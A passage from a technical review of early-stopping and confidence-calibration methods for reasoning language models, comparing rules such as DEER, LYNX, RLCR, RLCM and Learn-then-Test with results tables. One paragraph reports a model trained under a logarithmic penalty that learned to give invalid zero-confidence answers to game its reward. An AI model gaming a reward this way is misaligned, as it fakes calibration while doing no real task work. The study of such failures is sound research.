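Finally, Min and colleagues' questions were harder. Full reasoning was wrong on 32% of them, averaged over benchmarks, compared with about 17% in Mo and colleagues' development set. Difficulty is only part of the explanation, because 32% of the first confident answers were still wrong with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, which both papers used. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) reports a similar problem with stopping based on the confidence of a single step, which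 gave 44% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55% for full reasoning.

Published results for the same agreement rule also vary widely. Mo and colleagues ran Dynasor's released rule at its default setting with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and accuracy fell by 56 points. Min and colleagues found a drop of 12 points with the same model, although their benchmarks were harder on average, so the two versions of the rule must have stopped the model at very different stages of its reasoning. The table shows how many points of accuracy each rule lost at its default settings on mathematics and science in the audit by Nguyen and colleagues.

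| Model | DEER | Answer Convergence | Dynasor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.1 | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.6 | 14.6 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.1 | 10.0 | 22.2 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 3.4 | 4.4 | 12.6 |

In the audit, Answer Convergence came much closer to DEER than in the earlier tests, but it scored lower than DEER on all five models on the combined measure of accuracy and token use. On every model except Gemma 4 E4B, DEER lost more than the 0.3 to 2.8 points it lost in Mo and colleagues' test, where the researchers had chosen its thresholds using development questions.

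Agreement can still be useful alongside confidence. PUMA, Min and colleagues' own rule, requires both. Removing the agreement condition lowered its accuracy with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 2.9 points, and removing the confidence condition lowered it by 6.5. Mo and colleagues suggest requiring the same answer to two differently worded prompts, which would be hard to satisfy early in a trace and easy later, but they have not tested this.

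### A rule in which stability beat confidence

Lee, Han and Kim's *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (October 2026) reported that a signal based on agreement did better than confidence. The signal, called stability, is the number of identical trial answers in a row, capped at eight, divided by eight. They compared it with confidence and with EAT's entropy of the first answer token on three models and four sets of mathematics problems.

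The paper tests each signal in two kinds of stopping rule. One compares the signal with a fixed threshold, chosen on 50 questions with known answers. The other, the paper's own, accumulates evidence from how far the signal rises above its recent average. The table gives the best accuracy each rule reached within 50% and 80% of the tokens, when it could stop only to return an answer. Full reasoning reached 72.6%. A dash means no setting of the rule used so few tokens.

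| Signal | Fixed threshold, 50% of tokens | Fixed threshold, 80% | Recent average, 50% of tokens | Recent average, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 40.8% | 58.9% | – | 61.1% |
| First-token entropy | 54.5% | 68.3% | – | 63.6% |
| Stability | 53.8% | 64.1% | 56.7% | 69.0% |

With a fixed threshold, stability was no better than first-token entropy at these two budgets. It was clearly better only with the rule that responds to change. Lee and colleagues explain that confidence and entropy tend to level off near their best values once the reasoning is on track. A rise in confidence from 0.97 to 0.99 adds almost no evidence, while stability rises from 0.125 to 1 as the model repeats an answer eight times.

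The confidence signal in this comparison also differs from DEER's. Lee and colleagues averaged the token probabilities of each paragraph of reasoning, whereas DEER averages those of a trial answer, so their result doesn't show that stability would beat DEER's score.

Stopping when successive answers agree is not safe by Mo and colleagues' standards. With 80% of the tokens, this stability rule was 3.6 points less accurate than full reasoning, and their balanced gate allows a loss of only 2 points for that saving. With 50% of the tokens, the rule lost 15.9 points.

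## Making the scores more accurate

Confidence was usually a better stopping signal than agreement, but models using it still stopped on some wrong answers. An operator can set a stricter threshold, which uses more tokens, or try to improve the score. The methods for doing this range from applying a formula to the finished score to retraining the whole model. Most papers judge these methods by expected calibration error (ECE), but an operator who sets the threshold on questions with known answers has already compensated for much of that error. A method helps with stopping only if it gives higher accuracy for the same number of tokens.

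### Rescaling the score

The cheapest repairs leave the model alone and fit a curve from raw scores to observed accuracy, using answers already marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling fits a single constant $T$. For a score $c$ that stands for the chance of being right, it divides the log-odds by $T$ to get a new score $c'$:

$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The software picks the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on the marked answers. A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5.

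Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities, fits two constants, $a$ and $b$:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(a s + b))}$$

Here $s$ is the raw score, or its log-odds if the score is already a probability. Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never decreases. If answers scored 0.90 are right 82% of the time and an equal number scored 0.95 are right 78% of the time, it gives both groups a score of 0.80. Because it assumes no formula, it needs more marked answers than the other two methods.

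In the earlier example of 100 answers, 60 had a confidence of 0.95 and were right 80% of the time, and 40 had a confidence of 0.60 and were right 65% of the time. The best $T$ for these answers is 2.04. The log-odds of 0.95 are 2.94, and dividing by 2.04 gives 1.44, which corresponds to a score of 0.81.

| Method | 0.95 becomes | 0.60 becomes | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
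| Temperature scaling | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Platt scaling | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.59 |

Temperature scaling corrects the overconfident group's score of 0.95 but makes the underconfident group's score of 0.60 less accurate, because a single constant cannot lower one and raise the other. Platt scaling and isotonic regression fit both groups exactly, but this is easy with only two distinct scores.

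The AUROC is the same in every row because these curves keep the scores in the same order. If the threshold is rescaled too, the rule stops at the same points as before, so rescaling improves the ECE but not the accuracy for a given number of tokens. Platt scaling can improve the ranking only when higher raw scores go with less accurate answers, in which case the fitted $a$ is negative and reverses the order.

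Temperature scaling can change how questions rank by top score if the software applies it to the whole list of options rather than to the top score alone. Suppose one question has two options with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has a top option at 0.65 and 35 others at 0.01 each. With $T = 2$, the top scores become 0.55 and 0.19, so the order reverses. Fitting the temperature does not ensure that the new order is better.

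A correction can reliably improve the ranking only if it uses information that the score does not contain. Park and colleagues' retrained process reward model took this information from the question and the steps so far. The model's internal computation is another source.

### Classifiers that read hidden states

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and the model derives its output probabilities from the last layer's hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier to predict from hidden states whether an answer would be right. *The Zero-Step Thinking* describes an early version, ProbeConf, which reads the last layer's hidden state at the end of each stretch of reasoning and stops the reasoning when the predicted probability of a right answer passes a threshold. Reading a hidden state also takes much less computation than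 generating a trial answer. *SpecExit* (2025) gives this as a main reason for the approach, since the delay from trial answers can cancel the time saved by shorter reasoning.

Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025), in *LYNX*, built a stopping rule on such a classifier:

1. The model writes full traces for 1,400 to 2,800 problems from the MATH dataset.
2. At every "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively", the software cuts a copy of the trace and makes the model answer. The label is 1 if that answer is right and 0 otherwise.
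3. The classifier learns to predict the label from the hidden states of three layers, two in the middle and the last, at the cue word.
4. In use, the software runs the classifier at each cue word and stops the reasoning if the score passes a threshold set on other MATH problems. Only then does the model write an answer.

The classifier's raw score is not calibrated, because training gives right and wrong labels equal total weight. If only 20% of the training answers were right, a point with a 20% chance of being right can be expected to score about 0.5. The threshold has to account for this distortion.

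The table compares LYNX with DEER. For each benchmark, it uses the LYNX setting whose token saving was closest to DEER's. The figures show accuracy, with the share of tokens saved in brackets.

| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: full reasoning | DEER | LYNX | QwQ-32B: full reasoning | DEER | LYNX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 69.1 (59%) | 78.7 (55%) | 95.2 | 94.3 (36%) | 92.7 (33%) |
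| MATH-500 | 68.0 | 66.8 (60%) | 70.2 (60%) | 91.0 | 90.6 (22%) | 90.8 (22%) |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 57.5 (47%) | 60.0 (42%) | 90.0 | 87.5 (15%) | 85.0 (18%) |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 (32%) | 23.3 (37%) | 70.0 | 60.0 (3%) | 66.7 (12%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 40.5 | 41.4 (54%) | 41.2 (46%) | 84.6 | 84.9 (39%) | 84.8 (35%) |

With the small model, LYNX was more accurate than DEER at a similar token cost on all four mathematics benchmarks. With QwQ-32B, neither was clearly better. LYNX led by two problems on AIME, and DEER led by one on AMC.

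The gains over full reasoning are harder to interpret. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 12 points on MATH-500, but accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.2%, which is 8.2 points, or 12% in relative terms. Akgül and colleagues also cut off full reasoning at 13,000 tokens. The small model averaged more than that on AIME, so most of those traces must have hit the limit. For a third model, Nemotron-8B, LYNX raised GSM8K accuracy from 65.0% to 85.5%, and the researchers attribute much of the gain to traces that would otherwise have run out of tokens before giving an answer.

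The same MATH-trained classifier also worked on CommonsenseQA, where the strictest saving target tested cut the small model's tokens by 74% with no loss of accuracy. This is limited evidence of transfer, because CommonsenseQA questions may need little reasoning. Think-or-Not, another method that chooses between long and short reasoning, used 68% fewer tokens on the same dataset and scored 44.3%, almost four points above full reasoning.

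Other hidden-state classifiers have done less well. Dong and colleagues tested a linear classifier that reads a single layer, keeping the lost-correct risk below 5%. On MATH-500 it saved 14.1% of the tokens, about the same as a fixed token limit (13.7%) and much less than their trained rule based on trial answers (25.2%). On MMLU-Pro it saved less than either. When they also counted the compute for reprocessing the trace at each trial answer, the rule based on trial answers saved nothing, while the classifier still saved 9.5% on MATH-500 and the fixed limit saved 7.1%.

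Damani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on last-layer activations at the end of finished answers. When trained on mathematics, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.65 on mathematics but only 0.53, close to chance, on other subjects. On HotpotQA, it had a far lower ECE than the probability of the answer's tokens (0.10 compared with 0.36) but ranked answers much worse (AUROC of 0.55 compared with 0.72). An operator who chose between the two scores by ECE would have picked the worse one for deciding when to stop.

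### Rewarding honest confidence

The remaining repairs retrain the model. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers encourages overconfidence, so Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Under their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

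$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer stated with 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating the true chance that its answer is right. The remaining term, $p^2$, grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that chance is 70%, the model scores 0.49 on average by stating 70% and 0.40 by stating 100%.

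A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence but can reward wrong answers. The expected reward for an honest model is then

$$p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ the expected reward is −0.19. A model can do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence, which makes $p = 0$ and the reward 0. A real attempt has a higher expected reward only when its chance of success exceeds about 65%. The squared penalty removes this incentive because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a correct answer.

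Damani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a game in which the model saw at most five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one. The model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to do so almost every time, which gave it an ECE of 0 and an accuracy of 0%. With the squared penalty, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. This collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version was only slightly worse than RLCR.

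The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on correctness alone (RLVR), both starting from Qwen2.5-7B. "Other" is the average over question sets unlike the training data.

| Training questions | Confidence score | AUROC, similar | ECE, similar | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR, stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
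| HotpotQA | RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | RLVR, stated | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLVR, answer probability | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Mathematics | RLCR, stated | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on familiar questions. On other questions, accuracy rose by 2.3 points after training on HotpotQA and fell by 1.6 points after training on mathematics.

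The method improved ranking, but less than it improved ECE. On HotpotQA, the ECE fell to less than a tenth of its former value, yet the ordinary model's answer probability still ranked answers slightly better. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE was above 0.20, so a threshold of 0.95 cannot be relied on to mean 95% accuracy there. The method helped less with Qwen3-8B, where the ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

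Damani and colleagues used the stated confidence to weight votes among several answers, which beat a plain vote, but they did not test it for stopping. In a stopping rule, repeating the analysis at 14 checkpoints would add about 1,900 tokens, based on HotpotQA responses that averaged 249 tokens with it and 113 without it. Leaving the analysis out raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

### Widening the gap between right and wrong steps

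RLCR rewards confidence only at the end of the trace, whereas a stopping rule needs it along the way. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, propose RLCM, which trains confidence at intermediate points. At several points in each training trace, the software makes the model answer a number of times and records the share of right answers. A small classifier, trained alongside the model, predicts this share from the last layer's hidden state. The reward is

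$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\,(\bar C_{+} - \bar C_{-})$$

where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 or −1 for the final answer, $\bar C_{+}$ is the average confidence at points where at least half of the answers were right, and $\bar C_{-}$ is the average at the other points. Suppose the shares at four points are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the classifier's confidences are 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The gap is $0.80 - 0.45 = 0.35$, which adds 0.035 to the reward at the weight of 0.1 used in the paper's ablation tests.

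The gap would be largest if every confidence were 0 or 1, so this reward favours good ranking rather than calibration. The classifier becomes calibrated through its own training on the measured shares.

The researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with each method and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden-state classifier | 54.3% | 0.101 |
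| GRPO (correctness only) | Hidden-state classifier | 62.1% | 0.130 |
| RLCR | Stated confidence | 61.0% | 0.189 |
| RLCM | Hidden-state classifier | 61.8% | 0.091 |

Much of RLCM's advantage over RLCR seems to come from the classifier, since ordinary GRPO with a classifier also has a lower ECE than RLCR. Adding the margin reward lowers ECE further, from 0.130 to 0.091. Calibration also depends on where in the trace training applies the reward. On AIME 2024, a squared penalty on the classifier's confidence gave an ECE of 0.224 when applied only at the end of the trace and 0.064 when applied at intermediate points, almost as low as RLCM's 0.061.

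Wang and colleagues also tested using the scores to decide when to stop reasoning on AMC problems. Their rule ends a trace when confidence is high enough or stays low for long enough, with both thresholds chosen to meet a target accuracy. At comparable targets, RLCM used substantially fewer tokens than GRPO. RLCR's accuracy moved in jumps as the target changed, because the model output only a few distinct confidence values.

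This is a better test than ECE, but it still does not compare accuracy at equal token counts. The GRPO model overshot its targets, so some of its extra tokens increased its accuracy. The test also covers only one benchmark and omits DEER. Voting among several traces gives some independent evidence that RLCM's scores rank answers better. Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy by 1.5 points for RLCM and 0.4 for GRPO, and lowered it by 0.8 for RLCR.

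### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, keep RLCR's reward but have the model state a second figure, its confidence $c_r$ that the reasoning is sound, alongside its confidence $c_a$ in the answer. They then subtract a further penalty:

$$\lambda_{\text{pos}}(c_a - c_r)^2 \ \text{ if the answer is right}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{neg}}\,c_r^2 \ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

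The reward for a correct answer is smaller if the model is confident in the answer but not in the reasoning, and the penalty for a wrong answer is larger if the model is confident in the reasoning.

With both penalties in place, a model no longer gets the highest expected reward by stating its confidence accurately. If both weights are 0.5 and an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states 63% confidence in the answer and 44% in the reasoning. Understating confidence in this way could help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident.

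The table shows results after training on mathematics.

| Model and method | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.83 | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |

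For Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC improved both the ranking and the ECE. For Qwen2.5-7B on other subjects, it lowered the ECE but left the AUROC close to chance, so a stopping rule would gain almost nothing. On the same model and subjects, the penalty for wrong answers alone lowered the ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, while the penalty for right answers alone gave an ECE of 0.21.

Lee and Lee tested abstention and found fewer errors among the answers the model kept. They did not use the scores to end a trace early, so the effect on accuracy for a given number of tokens is unknown.

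### Training on the model's own confidence

In September 2026, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues reported in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* that training a model to predict its own confidence shortens its reasoning, even with no stopping rule. Their method, ConfSFT, does not need answers marked right or wrong. The model writes traces for old AIME problems, and before each "Wait" the software draws a trial answer and computes the geometric mean of its token probabilities, much as DEER does. It rounds the result up to the next even percentage. The model then learns to put that figure, such as "72%", into a sentence about its confidence so far. Only the figure's tokens count towards the training loss, so a shorter trace is never directly rewarded.

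After training, the model reasons and answers as usual, without being asked for its confidence. The table averages results over AIME 2025, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and two programming benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-8B | 64.1% | 65.2% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 60.8% | 60.1% | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 69.5% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.4% | 70.8% | 11% |

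ConfSFT improves accuracy on average for a given number of tokens, but some individual results are worse. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, accuracy fell by 2.9 points for gpt-oss-20b and 1.9 points for Qwen3-4B, both more than the margin of error.

The paper also reports very large accuracy losses for DEER, including a fall from 44.2% to 17.4% for Nemotron-8B on LiveCodeBench. That comparison is unfair to DEER because the researchers limited trial answers to 16 tokens, which is too few for most programs. On the other three benchmarks, DEER saved an average of 26% of Nemotron-8B's tokens and lost 2.7 points of accuracy, while ConfSFT saved 13% and gained about one point.

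It is not clear why the traces get shorter. When Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the confidence figures among the training examples, the traces no longer got shorter, so the effect depends on matching each figure to its own example. But replacing the figures with labels for whether the trial answer was right made Gemma's traces 6% longer and Nemotron's only 3% shorter. Better knowledge of when an answer is right is therefore unlikely to explain the shorter traces.

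ConfSFT does not correct the token probabilities it learns from. If a wrong trial answer has a probability of 0.99, the model learns to state 100%. The researchers found that the stated figures matched the token probabilities more closely after training, but they did not test whether the new figures would make a better signal for stopping.

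## Choosing thresholds with an error guarantee

With a well-trained score, an operator still has to choose a threshold. One method is to try several thresholds on questions with known answers and keep the one that saves the most tokens while losing no more than, say, 5% of the questions. With only a few hundred questions, the chosen threshold may lose more than 5% in use, because this method tends to pick thresholds that happened to lose few questions in the sample. A statistical test can correct for this, however badly calibrated the score is.

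### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a general procedure for choosing a setting such as a threshold. The operator picks a risk target $\alpha$ and an error level $\delta$, and the procedure returns a threshold $\hat\lambda$ whose true risk $R$ satisfies

$$\Pr\bigl(R(\hat\lambda) \leq \alpha\bigr) \geq 1 - \delta$$

For a stopping rule, $R$ can be the lost-correct risk. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the operator can be 95% confident that the rule loses at most 5% of all questions. Dong and colleagues apply the procedure as follows:

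1. The operator lists candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the calibration questions, which are labelled questions kept for this test.
2. The model reasons to the end on all $n$ calibration questions. For each candidate, the software counts the number of questions $k$ that the rule would have lost.
3. The software computes a p-value for each candidate. This is the probability of losing $k$ questions or fewer if the true risk were exactly $\alpha$, or $\Pr[\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \leq k]$.
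4. Starting with the strictest candidate, the software certifies each one whose p-value is at most $\delta$, and stops at the first that fails.
5. The operator deploys the certified candidate with the lowest average cost, or full reasoning if no candidate is cheaper.

Here is an invented example with 200 calibration questions and both levels at 5%.

| Threshold | Questions lost | p-value | Tokens saved | Result |
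|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.0004 | 8% | Certified |
| 0.98 | 2 | 0.002 | 14% | Certified |
| 0.97 | 4 | 0.026 | 21% | Certified |
| 0.95 | 7 | 0.213 | 30% | Fails |
| 0.90 | 12 | – | 41% | Not tested |

The operator deploys a threshold of 0.97 rather than 0.95. The 0.95 threshold lost 3.5% of the sample, but a rule with a true risk of 5% would do at least that well 21% of the time, so the evidence is too weak to show that the threshold's true risk is below 5%.

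Testing several candidates normally gives several chances to certify an unsafe one. The fixed order avoids this because the procedure must certify the first unsafe candidate before it can test any later ones, and it makes that first error at most 5% of the time. The better-known Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of candidates. Here it would require a p-value of at most 0.01, resulting in a threshold of 0.98 and a saving of 14%.

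Nothing in the procedure requires the score to be a probability, but a misleading score will pass only at strict thresholds.

The procedure needs at least 59 questions to certify a candidate, because even one that loses none of $n$ questions has a p-value of $0.95^n$, which first falls below 0.05 at $n = 59$. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder test that works for any loss between 0 and 1, would need 600 questions to certify the same candidate. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, with 99 to 660 calibration questions, replacing the binomial test with Hoeffding's inequality cut the average saving of their trained rule from 22.7% to 0.9%. Keeping the binomial test but correcting for every threshold cut the saving to 13.8%.

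The guarantee holds on average over questions from the same source as the calibration questions, not for each individual answer. Users cannot tell when the model has missed a correct answer by stopping early.

### Conformal Thinking: a threshold for giving up

A threshold for stopping when confident doesn't shorten reasoning on questions where the model never becomes confident. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) add a lower threshold at which the model gives up. A constant lower threshold would stop only traces whose confidence falls, so theirs rises with the number of reasoning steps along an S-shaped curve. The model may continue only while its confidence stays above the curve.

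Each threshold has its own error measure. For the upper one, an error is any early stop on a wrong answer. This is stricter than the lost-correct risk, because it includes questions that full reasoning would also have got wrong. For the lower one, the loss of giving up at step $t$ out of a maximum of $T$ is the share of the remaining trial answers that would have been right:

$$\ell^- = \frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{k=t}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\text{trial answer } k \text{ is right}]$$

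If the rule gives up at step 6 of 10 and the trial answers at steps 8, 9 and 10 would have been right, the loss is 3/5.

The operator sets a tolerance for each error. The software measures the error on $n$ labelled questions, adds a safety margin of $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from Hoeffding's inequality, and accepts a threshold if the total is within the tolerance. It then picks the accepted combination of signal and threshold that wastes the fewest steps. The margin is large for small samples. With 50 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.17, so no threshold could meet a tolerance of 5%, even with no errors in the sample.

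Tests of the method with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems used 40 random splits, each with 50 calibration questions. The error on new questions stayed below the tolerance with the margin, but exceeded it in many splits without the margin, especially for the lower threshold.

The formal guarantee is somewhat weaker than this result suggests. The margin is valid for one candidate fixed in advance, but the experiments apply it to many candidates without further correction. Using both thresholds also weakens the guarantee for confident stops, because giving up on some questions changes the mix of those that remain.

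The benefit of giving up depends on how many questions the model can't solve. Wang, Suresh and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions in fixed proportions to measure this. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold provided most of the token savings. When half or fewer were solvable, the upper threshold alone saved almost no tokens, and adding the lower threshold reduced token use at similar accuracy.

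No signal was the most efficient at every tolerance, which is a reason to let the software choose among several. With Qwen3-8B, the software always chose a hidden-state classifier trained on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. The AIME test set covers 1983 to 2025, so the classifier's advantage there may come partly from having been trained on the same problems.

### Fixed limits compared with a trained rule

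Conformal Thinking treats the number of tokens as one possible signal. Dong and colleagues use a fixed token limit as the baseline that any other rule has to beat, because it needs no training and only one trial answer. They certified fixed limits and a trained rule at the same risk target on 15 combinations of four models and five benchmarks.

Their trained rule is a logistic regression that estimates at each checkpoint whether stopping is safe. It uses eight features:

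- the number of tokens so far and the position of the checkpoint
- the average log-probability and entropy of the trial answer's tokens
- three measures of agreement with earlier trial answers
- how often the trace contains words such as "wait"

At a 5% target, the fixed limit saved an average of 20.5% of the tokens across the 15 combinations, and the trained rule saved 22.7%. The savings varied widely between combinations, as these five show.

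| Benchmark and model | Fixed limit, 5% target | Trained rule, 5% target | Fixed limit, 20% target | Trained rule, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | 59.4% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | 55.0% | 51.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | 70.6% | 72.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.2% | 23.9% | 71.2% | 69.0% |

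The fixed limit does well on MMLU-Pro because full reasoning gets many of the questions wrong. Stopping early on those questions cannot lose a correct answer. Full reasoning also fails often on GPQA-Diamond, but some of its correct answers come very late. For one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually solve there, the answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A fixed limit has to be high enough for these late answers, while the trained rule can stop sooner on other questions.

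The two confidence features helped only on some benchmarks. Removing them lowered the trained rule's saving by an average of 9.7 points on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the two Qwen3 models, but raised it by 1.1 to 7.2 points on MMLU-Pro for all four models.

The cheaper type of rule also changed at least once in 8 of the 15 combinations as the risk target rose from 5% to 20%. The price of trial answers matters too. When re-sending the trace cost a quarter as much per token as generating it, the fixed limit was in every combination cheaper than the trained rule with 14 checkpoints.

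An operator can avoid guessing which type of rule will save more by certifying both on the same calibration questions, each at half the error level, and deploying whichever passing rule saves the most. This saved 23.7% on average, more than using either type everywhere. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the savings were within 3.6 percentage points of the better type's. The exception was GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where this method saved 7.6%, compared with 19.2% for the trained rule alone. With only 99 calibration questions, a rule can lose one question and still pass at the full error level, but it can't lose any at half that level.

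### Predicting a lost question instead of a wrong answer

Dong and colleagues train their rule to predict whether stopping is safe, not whether the trial answer is right, because the risk target limits lost questions.

Suppose a model is still reasoning about 100 similar questions at a checkpoint. Its trial answer is right for 30 of them and wrong for 70, and further reasoning would correct 10 of the wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated classifier trained to predict whether the trial answer is correct gives these questions a score of 0.30, so the model keeps reasoning about all of them. One trained to predict whether stopping is safe gives them 0.90, because stopping would lose a correct answer on only 10.

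Training on correctness saved 3.6 to 9.7 points less on GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, and 0.7 to 16.3 points less on MMLU-Pro. When the trained rule used the correctness label, most of its shortfall against the fixed limit on MMLU-Pro came from questions that full reasoning got wrong.

An operator should not show the safety score to users as a confidence score, because in the example it is 0.90 for answers that are wrong 70% of the time.

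### When the questions change

A certified threshold is safe only for questions like those used to test it. Dong and colleagues took rules certified on one benchmark and ran them unchanged on another with the same model. The fixed limit and the trained rule each exceeded the 5% risk target on 18 of the 44 benchmark pairs. Their worst losses were 50.8% and 45.0% of all questions, respectively.

The results depended mostly on the direction of the move. When rules were calibrated on a benchmark with shorter traces than the one they were applied to, the fixed limit exceeded the target in 17 of 22 pairs and the trained rule in 16 of 22. With Qwen3-8B, for example, moving from GSM8K to MATH-500 lost about 22% of the questions with either rule. Rules moved in the other direction rarely exceeded the target but wasted tokens. The fixed limit saved 6.7% of tokens on average, but would have saved 24.3%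 if calibrated on the benchmark it was applied to.

A fixed limit uses no confidence score, yet it failed as often as the trained rule, so poor calibration is not the only reason thresholds fail to transfer. The questions also differ in how much reasoning they need.

Repeating the certification on questions from the new benchmark brought the average risk back below 5% in all 44 pairs, even when the trained rule kept its old classifier. With 50 or fewer new questions, no candidate could pass, so the model had to reason in full. With 200, the fixed limit saved 19.1% on average, compared with 23.8% when half of the new benchmark's questions were available. Switching benchmarks changes the questions more abruptly than a service would usually experience, so these failure rates are probably higher than an operator would usually see.

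Wang, Suresh and colleagues report better results after moving thresholds between AIME and GPQA-Diamond. With their safety margin, the error stayed below the tolerance. The margin is wide enough to absorb some of the change between datasets, but it requires more tokens. The lower threshold still became less reliable when they calibrated it on short traces and used it on long ones.

### Accumulating evidence without labelled questions

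The stopping rule of Lee and colleagues avoids calibration questions. It follows a signal $s_t$ along a single trace and accumulates evidence that the signal is rising. The preferred signal is stability, which is the number of identical trial answers in a row, up to a cap.

The evidence works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1. After each paragraph of reasoning, the gambler bets that the signal will be above its own slow moving average $e_t$. Wealth after $t$ paragraphs is

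$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(s_i - e_i)\bigr)$$

The fraction bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier paragraphs and never exceeds one half. When wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, the model stops reasoning and returns its current answer. If the signal stays 0.5 above its average and the bet is at its maximum, wealth grows by a factor of 1.25 per paragraph. Wealth then reaches 10, the threshold for $\alpha = 0.1$, after 11 paragraphs, and 100, the threshold for $\alpha = 0.01$, after 21.

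This process is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value cannot exceed 1 if there is nothing to find, whenever one stops. Here, "nothing to find" means that the signal has no tendency to exceed its average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then limits the chance of a false alarm:

$$\Pr\Bigl(\sup_t E_t \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}\Bigr) \leq \alpha$$

To see why the inequality holds, suppose the gambler's wealth reached 10 on more than 10% of traces. A gambler who quit at that moment would finish with more than $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ on average, which is impossible if the bets are not favourable. The inequality covers the highest wealth ever reached, so the software can check after every paragraph without raising the false-alarm rate above $\alpha$. If the software instead compares a fresh score with a fixed threshold each time, repeated checks can push the rate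 above $\alpha$.

A parallel process bets that the signal will fall, and the model gives up when that process reaches its own limit.

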